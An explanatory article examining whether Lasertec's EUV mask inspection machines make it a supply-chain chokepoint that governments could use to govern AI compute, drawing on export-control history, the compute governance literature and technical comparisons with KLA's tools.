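# Lasertec as a chokepoint for advanced AI chips: the argument in the compute governance literature

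## Lasertec and its place in the making of AI chips

Lasertec is a Japanese company that makes inspection machines for the semiconductor industry. Its best-known products find defects in masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of a chip, and in mask blanks, the coated plates that mask shops turn into masks. Chipmakers print the most advanced AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Lasertec is the only company that sells a machine for inspecting patterned EUV masks with light of that wavelength, which is called actinic inspection.

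People who work on AI policy discuss Lasertec because its position may give the Japanese government some influence over who can make advanced AI chips. Training a leading AI system takes a great deal of compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Compute governance uses control over compute, or knowledge of who has it, to pursue AI policy aims, such as holding back a rival state's military AI or checking that a developer keeps to a safety rule. Some steps in chipmaking are chokepoints, which have very few suppliers and no ready substitute. A government with authority over a supplier at a chokepoint may gain leverage, the ability to change what another state or firm does by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to supply. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or services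 abroad.

In the best-known texts on compute governance, this argument is about other companies, chiefly the Dutch toolmaker ASML, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American chip designer Nvidia. (A toolmaker makes machines for chip factories and mask shops.) Applying it to Lasertec is largely an inference, and whether that inference holds depends on what Lasertec's machines do in the supply chain and who buys them.

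### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google or another company designs an AI chip in software and sends the files to a chipmaker, most often TSMC. A mask shop, which may belong to the chipmaker, turns each layer of the design into a mask. In the factory, machines coat a silicon wafer with light-sensitive photoresist, project the mask's pattern onto it, develop the photoresist, and etch the pattern into the wafer. They repeat this for dozens of layers. The finished chips are packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Server makers mount the packages on boards, and cloud companies install the boards by the tens of thousands in data centres.

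The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the chipmaker can print. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres in its most advanced form. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with it by splitting one layer over several masks and exposures, but this takes longer and is less accurate. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip of 2020, came from a TSMC process that used DUV alone, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which cannot buy EUV scanners, has made AI chips for Huawei in the same way. Nvidia's next generation, the H100, moved to a process that uses EUV for the finest layers. A chipmaker can therefore produce a useful AI chip without EUV, but the leading companies all rely on it, though they still print most of their layers with DUV.

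Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner (the machine that does the printing) works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask has to be a mirror too. Its blank begins as a six-inch square of glass that barely expands when it warms. The blank maker, usually Hoya or AGC of Japan, coats the glass with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon films, each pair about seven nanometres thick, which together reflect roughly 70% of the light. It then adds a top layer that absorbs EUV. The mask shop draws the circuit pattern with an electron beam and etches away the absorber wherever the mask should reflect light.

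Faults can enter at either stage. A bump only a nanometre or two high under the mirror films can distort the reflected light enough to show up on the wafer. Blank inspection is meant to catch such defects before a mask shop spends many hours writing a pattern on top. Inspection of the patterned mask then checks for misplaced absorber, stray particles and blank defects that the pattern does not cover. Masks also pick up contamination in use, so chipmakers keep checking them. Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) lists incoming inspection and periodic monitoring of EUV masks as uses for its newest actinic machine, the ACTIS A200HiT, which works three times as fast as its predecessor.

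Mask defects matter more for AI chips than for most others because AI chips are larger. A scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, then moves across the wafer and prints the same pattern again. A mask for a phone chip has room for several copies of the design, so a single defect spoils only one of them. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its mask has room for only one copy. A defect in a critical spot would spoil every chip printed from that mask until somebody noticed.

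ASML and TSMC announced in September 2026 that they want to replace six-inch masks with 12-inch ones for High NA EUV, a newer kind of scanner that gathers light over a wider angle and prints finer detail. With today's masks, these scanners expose only half the usual field, which is a drawback for makers of very large chips. According to Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers*, TSMC plans to bring High NA into volume production from 2030, set up a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and be fully ready to use them by 2033. Equipment built for six-inch masks, including Lasertec's, would presumably need to be redesigned or replaced. The change could extend Lasertec's lead or give a competitor a chance to compete on equal terms.

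### Four toolmakers and their rivals

ASML builds the scanners. It has no competitor in EUV, though the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon still compete with it in DUV. Fortune (2024) put the price of an EUV scanner at $200 million or more, and that of advanced versions above $300 million. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that customers were eager to secure orders for 2030 and that demand was likely to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028.

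Zeiss, the German optics company, makes the mirrors inside those scanners. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections, and any surface roughness reduces the light further and blurs the image. No other company supplies mirrors for commercial EUV scanners. Nikon and Canon have long experience with lithography lenses, but they use it for DUV. ASML owns just under a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business, and the two companies design their products together, so a customer can't avoid one by going to the other.

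Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes the machine that stands beside the scanner. The machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film of photoresist, passes the wafer to the scanner, and develops the pattern when the wafer comes back. Screen in Japan, Semes in South Korea (part of the Samsung group) and Kingsemi in China sell competing machines, but Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all of those used with EUV scanners.

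Lasertec sells machines that inspect both mask blanks and patterned masks. Its main rival is the American company KLA, whose machines examine EUV masks with DUV light or electron beams. The most contested point in the case for Lasertec as a chokepoint is how well KLA's machines could replace actinic inspection.

Lasertec also differs from the other three companies in that its mask inspection machines do not handle wafers. Every wafer with an EUV layer passes through an ASML scanner, which uses Zeiss mirrors, and a coating and developing machine, which is nearly always Tokyo Electron's. A factory that lost access to a Lasertec machine could keep printing chips, but with less assurance that its masks were sound. The loss would spoil chips and slow work on new designs, and its effects would be harder to predict than those of a missing scanner.

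### From X-ray cameras to EUV

Lasertec opened in 1960 as Tokyo ITV (industrial television) Laboratory and developed medical X-ray cameras as a subcontractor of Matsushita Communication Industrial. In 1975 it made its first product for the chip industry, a machine that found pinholes in masks, according to Lasertec's *Milestones*. A year later it launched an automated mask inspection system. Until then people had checked masks by eye, according to Lasertec's *World's first systems*. By the company's own figures, the system raised the share of defects found from 60% to nearly 100% (Lasertec, 2025). By 1980 business was good enough for the company to give up all subcontracting work, and in 1986 it took its present name.

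For the next three decades Lasertec specialized in several small markets, including display panels and microscopes. EUV made it a larger company. In 2017 it launched the ABICS E120, which inspects mask blanks with EUV light, and Fortune dates its lead over competitors to that year. The chokepoint argument relies more on a later machine, the ACTIS A150 of 2019, which was the first to inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light.

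Lasertec outsources production to subcontractors and assembles only prototypes in-house, to make sure that others can build the design. Roughly 70% of its people are engineers. A rival would mostly have to reproduce its design knowledge, which is slow to acquire and hard to buy. But Lasertec also depends on parts and labour from firms it doesn't own, so part of any chokepoint may lie earlier in the supply chain.

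In June 2024 Scorpion Capital, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, alleged that Lasertec was a fraud and that its next EUV product was a hoax. Lasertec rejected the allegations. Its customers have kept ordering since, which would be hard to explain if the machines didn't work.

### Revenue, customers and sales by region

Lasertec's sales rose fivefold, from 42.6 billion yen in the year to June 2020 to 213.5 billion in the year to June 2024, according to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2024). In the year to June 2026, sales were 230.5 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), down 8.3% from the year before. The company is very profitable, with operating income that year of 105.3 billion yen, or 46% of sales. It is much smaller than ASML, whose scanners its machines support and which took in $13 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to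 Shilov.

The fall in sales is weak evidence about demand, because Lasertec often records revenue from a machine the year after it is ordered. New orders more than doubled over the same twelve months, from 105.2 billion to 237.5 billion yen, and Lasertec attributes the recovery to customers' spending on chips for AI. Its workforce remains small, with 1,163 employees at the end of June 2025, up from 529 in 2021, according to Stock Analysis' *Lasertec Corporation (TYO:6920)*.

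Few companies print chips with EUV light, so the market for EUV inspection machines is small. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main ones that use it to make processors, and SK Hynix and Micron use it to make memory. An interruption at Lasertec would therefore directly affect the industry's leading chipmakers. Lasertec depends on them too, because it has so few possible buyers for its most advanced machines that losing one would hurt it badly.

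Lasertec's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Third Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) break down sales by customer location for July to March of each financial year.

| Region | Nine months to March 2025 (billion yen) | Nine months to March 2026 (billion yen) | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 29.1 | 49.2 | 29% |
| United States | 43.9 | 44.6 | 26% |
| Taiwan | 55.8 | 31.4 | 19% |
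| Japan | 16.2 | 20.3 | 12% |
| Rest of Asia | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11% |
| Europe | 10.0 | 5.6 | 3% |
| Total | 168.8 | 169.5 | 100% |

The regional shares swing a lot, as one would expect when a company sells a modest number of very expensive machines to a few buyers. Taiwan fell from first place to third in a year. South Korea's rise fits the boom in HBM, since Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply there, although the filing doesn't name the buyers behind each figure.

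Lasertec has had a subsidiary in Shanghai since 2017, but its revenue breakdown doesn't list China separately. Any sales there fall under the rest of Asia, so China's share for those nine months cannot have been above 11%. The rest-of-Asia figure also includes DUV tools and other products, so it doesn't show how much EUV equipment, if any, went to China. About nine-tenths of Lasertec's revenue comes from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and Europe, so the company would keep most of its income even if Japan forbade every sale to China. Most of the chipmakers that depend on Lasertec are also in places friendly to Japan.

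Lasertec also services the machines it sells. Services brought in 58.6 billion yen in the year to June 2026, a quarter of all sales and 36.5% more than the year before. Lasertec U.S.A.'s *TCFD Disclosure Report* describes how the subsidiary sells the equipment and maintains it at customers' sites, with service engineers as far away as Dresden in Germany, Maynooth in Ireland and Kiryat Gat in Israel. Intel has a factory in Kiryat Gat and another a few kilometres from Maynooth. A government could therefore try to put pressure on an existing customer by restricting maintenance as well as new machines, if its export controls covered services and the customer couldn't keep the equipment running without Lasertec's engineers.

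## How the literature gets from few suppliers to government leverage

The idea that a government could use Lasertec to influence AI borrows its structure from a broader argument about chips. That argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing and running the most advanced AI takes a great deal of compute.
2. Compute on that scale requires advanced chips.
3. Making those chips requires tools that very few companies sell.
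4. The home governments of those companies can require licences for their exports, and can refuse them.
5. Those governments can therefore influence who gets compute.

The argument depends most on the third premise, that chipmakers require the machine and do not merely use it. If they could manage without it, refusing a licence would only inconvenience them, even if one company sold nearly every machine of that kind. The argument therefore applies to Lasertec only if chipmakers require its mask inspection machines, and the general texts do not establish that they do.

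Control over toolmakers also gives governments less direct leverage than it seems. Toolmakers sell to chipmakers and mask shops, so refusing a licence affects who can make advanced chips, probably with a delay. It doesn't affect chips already in data centres, and a Chinese AI company that rents Nvidia chips abroad might not notice it. Controls on tools therefore work best alongside controls on the chips themselves. The United States imposed both on China in October 2022.

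### Denial, tracking and enforcement

Governments could use this influence to deny a rival the means of making advanced chips, as the United States has tried to do with China. They could also use it to track where companies are building capacity to make them, or to enforce an agreement by cutting off a state that broke it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) divide the possibilities a little differently, arguing that control of compute can give governments more visibility into AI development, more say in how AI capabilities are allocated, and more power to enforce rules.

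Denial, tracking and enforcement require different things of a supplier. Denial fails if the target can find a substitute, so the machine has to be close to indispensable. Tracking requires less. If nearly every mask shop that works with EUV bought a Lasertec machine because it was the best available, Lasertec's delivery records would show roughly where EUV capacity was growing, even if a mask shop that wanted to hide could manage without one. This Lasertec example is an inference from the general argument. Enforcement requires a threat that the other state believes and can't prepare for by stockpiling machines and spare parts.

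The uses can also conflict. A state that can't buy foreign tools has a strong reason to develop its own, which foreign governments can neither track nor withhold. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the problems with compute governance. They also report the defence analyst Paul Scharre's worry that Washington acted too early and would have been wiser to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate.

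### What makes compute governable

The best-known statement of the general case is probably by Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and various universities and institutes. They begin with the first premise, reporting that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers kept paying for it because more compute reliably produced more capable systems.

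They then give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent. Compute is detectable because a large training site is hard to hide when a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated, which makes chips easier to find, withhold and count.

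The evidence cited for concentration is about the most familiar companies. TSMC held about 90% of the 2020 contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, and ASML was the only maker of EUV scanners. New suppliers can't appear quickly, because EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The discussion of supply chain concentration does not mention Lasertec.

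A footnote adds that chipmakers might be able to produce high-end chips without EUV, though with a significant loss of efficiency. This caveat is a particular problem for the argument about Lasertec, because a chipmaker that doesn't use EUV doesn't need Lasertec's actinic machines. SMIC already uses DUV alone, so withholding an actinic machine wouldn't stop its present production, though it might hold back a later move to EUV if China built its own scanner.

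Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge several risks. Monitoring compute could invade people's privacy and leak commercial or strategic secrets, and control over compute could concentrate power in too few hands. Such control may also fail, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, some dangerous models need little compute, and companies and states will look for ways around the rules. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies. They disagree considerably among themselves about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

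### Mask inspection in the CSET study

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) mapped the suppliers in much more detail in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They went through the industry category by category, mostly with 2019 data, to find where China depended on others. They estimated that American companies contributed 39% of the value of the whole chain, companies from allied countries and regions 53%, and Chinese companies 6%. The gap was wider in tools for chip factories, where American companies had 44% of the market, Japanese companies 29%, European companies 23% and Chinese companies 1%.

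Khan and colleagues call advanced lithography equipment "China's top chokepoint". Only scanners can draw very fine patterns fast enough for mass production. The most advanced scanners are also the most expensive machines in the factory. The market for ASML's EUV scanners was worth $3.1 billion, and ASML shared the $5.8 billion market for the most advanced DUV scanners with Nikon.

The CSET study names Lasertec in a table on process control tools, which check for errors during manufacturing. Khan and colleagues list KLA, Lasertec, Zeiss and Applied Materials as the top companies in photomask inspection and repair, a $0.94 billion market in which Chinese companies had no share and no capability. They write that Japan, Germany and the United States produce almost all of these tools, which makes them a chokepoint for China. Their overview of chipmaking equipment groups mask inspection and repair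 with lithography as part of China's most critical chokepoint.

This supports the case for Lasertec less than it seems to. Khan and colleagues call something a "chokepoint" if advanced chip production needs it, only the United States and its allies make it, and China cannot make it well. Several companies in several countries can share such a chokepoint, and their governments then have leverage only if they act together. The study doesn't claim that Lasertec has any part of the market to itself. It couldn't have said much about actinic patterned mask inspection, since the first machine for it was new in 2019, and the table has no separate line for EUV. Lasertec has also grown so much since then that its 2019 market position is a poor guide to its current one.

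### Why Washington needed Tokyo and The Hague

When governments share a chokepoint, each is exposed to what the others do, as the United States found after it imposed its controls on 7 October 2022. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analysed the controls that month in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He and Emily Benson examined the allies' role in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* in March 2023. The American controls identified 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute, and also restricted components and technical advice. But foreign substitutes can emerge if someone has a reason to develop them.

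Before the controls, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had little reason to match the American machines. Doing so would have cost them billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market. Once American companies had to leave China, a newcomer could have had that large market to itself, then used its position there to compete with them elsewhere. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but might need as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, the United States would have given up revenue and strengthened its competitors while barely slowing China's military technology.

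In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the controls. They had not yet published their rules, so Allen and Benson had to infer much of the deal's content. Allen and Benson's sources confirmed that it restricted advanced lithography equipment and included a promise not to replace American tools. The lithography restriction mattered because, in their view, the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints are "even stronger" than the American ones. Together the two countries had more than 99% of the world market for scanners and steppers (a similar printing machine) in 2019, and Japan also led in photoresist processing machines and in the electron-beam tools that write masks.

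Allen and Benson never mention Lasertec. They count process control, the category in which CSET places mask inspection, among the fields where American companies are the dominant or only suppliers. Lasertec looks like a Japanese exception in a largely American field, so the danger they describe could also arise with the two countries' roles reversed. If Japan withheld Lasertec's machines from a customer, KLA would have a reason to fill the gap with an existing or new product. Tokyo would then need Washington to commit to preventing this, as Washington sought a similar commitment from Tokyo.

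*Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which Akhil Thadani and Allen wrote for CSIS later in 2023, covers Japan's position more broadly. It gives Japan about the same share of the equipment market as CSET did. Its text names Nikon, Canon, Tokyo Electron, Advantest and Disco, but not Lasertec. It also reports that 29% of Japanese equipment sales went to customers in China, so a broad ban would be costly for Japan's toolmakers. Lasertec is less exposed, with at most 11% of its recent sales there. The report also notes that chipmaking equipment in general needs constant support after the sale, so Lasertec's large service business is not unusual.

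### Whether the concentration will last

More recent writers have asked how long governments can count on the supply chain staying this narrow, and whether they should try to keep it narrow. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks they should. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes an international regime under which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. Tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

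Barnett therefore calls the concentration of the supply chain an asset that governments should preserve. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep production from spreading to more countries. Barnett argues that governments should, at a minimum, allow such equipment to go only to places that are likely to accept verification later. Barnett gives EUV scanners and high-bandwidth memory as examples and does not mention Lasertec. Still, the proposal gives a Japanese government that cared about AI safety a reason to license Lasertec's exports, even if it did not want to hold China back. It could ask for inspections in return for supply.

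Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful about the foundation. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that restrictions on chipmaking equipment are among the few that governments can use now. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. For the rest of this decade, governments may therefore have to use controls on toolmakers for purposes that better instruments could serve later.

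But Ansari warns that the concentration may not persist that long. China is investing heavily to end its dependence. One assessment Ansari cites describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in areas such as EUV, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. If the model is right, strict controls meant to preserve the concentration Barnett values could help end it.

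### Market share and dependence

Most of these texts move fairly quickly from the small number of suppliers to government leverage. An economist might object that a large market share doesn't show that anyone depends on the supplier. The best place to test this objection is Akimitsu (2026), published in *Artificial Intelligence*. The paper scores the concentration of many steps in the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies regard any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

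| Step | Index | Largest supplier or suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | top company, 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | top three, 63% |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | top three, 74% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | top company, about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC, 90% |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | China, 99% |
| EUV scanners | about 10,000 | ASML, 100% |

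(The gallium score is for countries, and the others are for companies.)

Akimitsu gives no score for mask inspection, and the score would depend heavily on how one defines the market. Actinic inspection of patterned EUV masks has one seller, so it would score 10,000. If the market also included KLA's rival machines and the two companies split it equally, the score would be 5,000. Four equal companies in CSET's broader category would score 2,500. These splits are only illustrative, but they show that defining the market already involves a judgement about substitutes, so a high score can't be evidence for that judgement. Akimitsu accepts the general point, and argues that the index is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard.

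Akimitsu also notes that a dominant company may be unable to raise its prices if rivals can enter easily or if its buyers are powerful. Lasertec's few large buyers certainly are powerful. But Lasertec could do serious harm, if at all, only by withholding deliveries, so its power to raise prices would matter little to a government. Its entire revenue is about $1.5 billion a year, at most about 0.3% of worldwide chip sales, which Thadani and Allen put at more than half a trillion dollars in 2022. Lasertec could therefore double its prices and hardly change the cost of the average chip.

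Gallium, a metal used in some chips, shows how such a threat can work and how others respond. China began to require export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. According to Akimitsu, companies have announced projects since 2023 to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, none of which needs a new mine.

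A factory without an actinic inspection machine can keep printing chips, whereas a factory that needs gallium and has none makes nothing. The factory's dependence on Lasertec is therefore measured by how many chips it would lose without the machine, and for how long. Akimitsu cites a study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, which found that natural disasters striking suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly those whose inputs were specific and hard to replace. Actinic inspection is certainly specific, but how hard it is to replace depends on which defects KLA's machines and other methods would miss.

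## What Lasertec's machines do and whether chipmakers could manage without them

A chipmaker that lost access to Lasertec's machines could still find mask defects in other ways. How much the loss would matter depends on the stage of inspection, because KLA is a strong competitor at some stages but Lasertec has no real competitor at others.

### From the blank to the factory

The blank maker scans the coated plate and records the position of each defect. The mask shop can then shift the circuit pattern slightly so that absorber covers the defects, since a flaw in the mirror does no harm where the mask should stay dark. This works only if the shop knows each position to within tens of nanometres.

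After writing the pattern and etching the absorber, the mask shop inspects the whole mask for possible defects. Many of these wouldn't affect a chip, so engineers review them at higher magnification. The industry's usual target is to catch any defect that would change the width of a printed feature by 10% or more. A repair machine can trim excess absorber or add missing material, but it can't easily remove a bump buried under the mirror films. The shop then reviews the repairs and inspects the mask again.

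The chipmaker's later checks are harder if the mask has a pellicle, a membrane that keeps particles off it. Silicon pellicles for EUV masks are less than 50 nanometres thick and let EUV light through, but they block DUV light. A DUV machine therefore can't inspect the mask until somebody takes the pellicle off, while an actinic machine can inspect through it.

### Light, image and reference

An actinic machine makes its light by firing a laser at molten tin, which becomes a hot plasma that gives off EUV. Scanners use the same principle, but they need a lot of total power to expose wafers quickly, while an inspection machine needs very bright light on a very small area. In *Actinic inspection technology enhancement for N3 node and beyond* (2023), Chang, Tseng and other engineers from TSMC and Lasertec describe an inspection source that holds the tin in a rotating crucible. They report that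 it ran stably for a month, compared with less than two weeks for conventional designs.

Mirrors in a vacuum focus the light on the mask, and more mirrors magnify the reflection onto a detector. A stage moves the mask through the beam until the machine has imaged all of it. Brighter light speeds this up but heats the pellicle, which limits how bright the light can be.

A computer then compares each image with a reference. If the mask has several copies of a chip, the reference can be the same spot on another copy, and any difference points to a defect. This is die-to-die inspection (a die is one chip's area on the mask or wafer). In die-to-database inspection, the computer generates the reference image from the design files. Lasertec's ACTIS machines can do both, as Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues (2023) explain in *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography*.

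The largest AI chips leave room for only one copy on the mask, so their makers must rely mostly on the database method. This is the harder of the two methods because the computer must predict how writing, etching and optics alter the designed shapes. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes using machine learning to generate the reference image, so that harmless roughness along the pattern's edges would interfere less. TSMC has written much of its own inspection software, which runs on graphics processors. It therefore depends on Lasertec more for light and optics than for analysis.

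### What DUV light misses

Actinic inspection has its clearest advantage with phase defects, which disturb the timing of the reflected light waves and may hardly change how much light the mirror reflects. Suppose a particle under the mirror films leaves a bump of height h. Light that reflects from the top of the bump travels a distance h less on the way down and h less on the way back. A full wavelength λ corresponds to a phase of 2π radians, so the bump shifts the phase by:

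2π × 2h/λ = 4πh/λ

A bump 1 nanometre high shifts the phase of the reflected light by about 53 degrees at the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but by under 4 degrees at 193 nanometres. When light from the bump mixes with an equal amount of light from the flat surface beside it, the 53-degree shift cuts the combined brightness by about 20%. The shift at 193 nanometres cuts it by about 0.1%, which is very hard to distinguish from noise.

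This calculation assumes that the light arrives vertically, although in a scanner it arrives about six degrees from vertical. It also assumes that the reflection follows the shape of the bump, but the films may flatten or widen the bump as they build up. That can make the bump harder for a DUV machine to detect, because DUV light fades quickly in the films and mainly reveals the top surface, while EUV light also reflects from the layers beneath.

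Lasertec's test results match what the physics predicts. In 2013 its prototype for inspecting blanks with EUV light detected test bumps 1 nanometre high and 33 nanometres wide. On a patterned mask, a bump 2 nanometres high and 200 nanometres wide was clearly visible in an ACTIS image but invisible in an image from Lasertec's DUV machine. *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography* (Todoroki and Miyai, 2023) concludes that DUV inspection finds some of the defects that would print but cannot find phase defects.

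The shorter wavelength also gives a sharper picture of the pattern itself. ACTIS has detected absorber defects less than 20 nanometres across, small enough that they change a printed contact hole by slightly under 10%. In *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, Min, Sung and colleagues (2024) tested the ACTIS A150 on masks for memory and processors and found that it had 4.7 times better resolution than DUV inspection and raised fewer false alarms. Lasertec's staff took part in many of these tests, so they are better evidence of what the machine can detect than of how much a chipmaker needs it.

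### One defect on a large chip

The damage from a missed mask defect depends on the size of the chip. Only one AI chip of about 800 square millimetres fits in the scanner's 858-square-millimetre field, so a fatal defect in the mask spoils every chip printed. Eight chips of about 100 square millimetres fit in the same field, so the defect spoils one in eight. If the factory prints 500 wafers before anybody notices, it loses all 500 wafers of the large chip, or the equivalent of about 63 wafers of the small one.

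Spare circuits can save some of those chips. The full design of Nvidia's H100 has 144 identical processing blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 switched on. If the mask defect ruins one block, Nvidia can switch that block off. But the defect would use up a spare on every chip printed with that mask, leaving fewer for the random flaws that every wafer has. A defect in circuitry that the whole chip shares could still make the chip unusable.

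### Lasertec's machines and the alternatives to them

Chiang and Hsiao, in *Leading EUV mask inspection provider aims for double-digit revenue growth*, call Lasertec the sole provider of inspection systems for patterned EUV masks. This claim is too broad, because KLA sells DUV machines that also inspect these masks.

Lasertec gave the dates of its early EUV products when it announced the A150 (Lasertec, 2019). It later added the A300 for High NA masks (Lasertec, 2023) and the faster A200HiT for chip factories (Lasertec, 2025).

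| Lasertec machine | Year | What it inspects | Light | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABICS E120 | 2017 | EUV mask blanks | EUV | KLA's FlashScan, which uses scattered laser light |
| MATRICS X8ULTRA | 2018 | Patterned masks | DUV | KLA's Teron 6xx and SL6xx series |
| ACTIS A150 | 2019 | Patterned EUV masks | EUV | KLA's Teron machines, with wafer checks |
| ACTIS A300 | 2023 | EUV masks, including those for High NA | EUV | No actinic rival |
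| ACTIS A200HiT | 2025 | EUV masks in chip factories | EUV | KLA's Teron SL6xx series, with wafer checks |

KLA's machines are serious competitors. KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* (a reticle is another name for a mask) recommends the Teron SL670e XP, since followed by a newer version, for checking EUV masks in factories that make 5- and 3-nanometre processors and advanced memory. This is a sales claim, but TSMC has published a test of a similar DUV method. In *A new 193nm inspection tool for N3 EUV mask inspection*, Huang, Wang and Lai (2023) evaluated Lasertec's X9ULTRA, a successor to the X8ULTRA, as a cheaper way to inspect masks for N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. After some adjustments to the optics, it detected every printable defect TSMC was looking for.

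This is the best evidence that a leading chipmaker could do much of its patterned-mask inspection without actinic tools. But the result came from die-to-die inspection, which doesn't work for a mask with only one copy of the chip, although TSMC was also developing a database method for the machine. TSMC also may not have been looking for phase defects, which it could have dealt with at the blank stage. And the X9ULTRA is itself a Lasertec product, so a customer that Lasertec could not supply at all would have to get similar results from KLA's machines.

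Electron beams can resolve finer details than DUV light. But a machine with a single beam takes too long to search a whole mask for the smallest defects, and electrons show little of a bump deep under the mirror films. Electron beams are more useful for examining a spot that another machine has already flagged.

Zeiss sells a microscope for that kind of review, the AIMS EUV, which uses EUV light to show how a scanner would image a defect, but it can't take over the job of searching the whole mask for defects. TSMC has developed its own actinic review system, which examines more than 80 sites an hour and is much faster than test prints, which took almost three days. But the patterned area of a full-field mask is about 104 by 132 millimetres, so if each view covered a square 10 micrometres wide, imaging the whole area at 80 views an hour would take nearly 200 years.

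The remaining option is to print a wafer and inspect it. KLA's *Reticle Qualification* describes a system called Agera that looks for faults which repeat in every exposure and so probably come from the mask. The scanner prints with EUV light, so a wafer can reveal phase defects, and the pellicle doesn't interfere. But small changes in line width are hard to pick out on a wafer, and each check uses time on an expensive scanner. KLA sells the method as a complement to mask inspection.

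### How chipmakers inspect masks now

Intel was using actinic inspection at its mask shop by early 2020, within months of the A150's release. Liang, Tezuka and colleagues (2020), in *EUV mask infrastructure and actinic pattern mask inspection*, reported that actinic inspection could detect defects on masks for 7- and 5-nanometre processors that DUV and electron-beam machines could not. At TSMC, Chang and colleagues credit it with making volume production possible at N3 and at N5, the 5-nanometre process. There is less public evidence about Samsung. Sloan (2024), in *Short-seller Scorpion Capital accuses Japan's most actively traded company*, lists Samsung, TSMC and Intel as companies that depend on EUV inspection machines. Min and colleagues probably tested Samsung's masks, because Samsung is the only large chipmaker that prints both memory and processors with EUV.

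The history of EUV production makes it hard to accept that actinic inspection of patterned masks is indispensable. Samsung announced volume production with EUV in 2018 and TSMC began in 2019, both before the A150 came out. In 2024, Min and colleagues wrote that DUV machines had done most EUV mask inspection until then.

A leading chipmaker that lost its ACTIS machines could probably fall back on DUV inspection and wafer checks, removing pellicles when it needed to inspect the mask directly. It would qualify new masks more slowly and take a greater risk with each one, especially with single-chip masks. The published tests measure how many defects each method finds, but not how many good chips a factory would lose. The fallback has become harder since 2019 because patterns are finer and each chip needs more EUV masks.

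Blank inspection gets less attention but may be harder to replace. Every supplier of EUV blanks was using Lasertec's actinic machine by about the time the A150 appeared. Without it, the mask shop wouldn't have a reliable map of the phase defects and couldn't position the pattern to cover them. DUV inspection of the finished mask would then miss those defects too. KLA's FlashScan can catch particles and pinholes on EUV blanks, but its laser light doesn't behave inside the films as EUV light does.

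The industry doesn't need many of these machines, however. Lasertec has reported that inspecting a blank takes 45 minutes, so one machine running continuously could inspect more than 11,000 a year. The main blank makers are Japanese, so most foreign chipmakers depend on the machine only through the blanks they buy.

### Scorpion Capital's accusations

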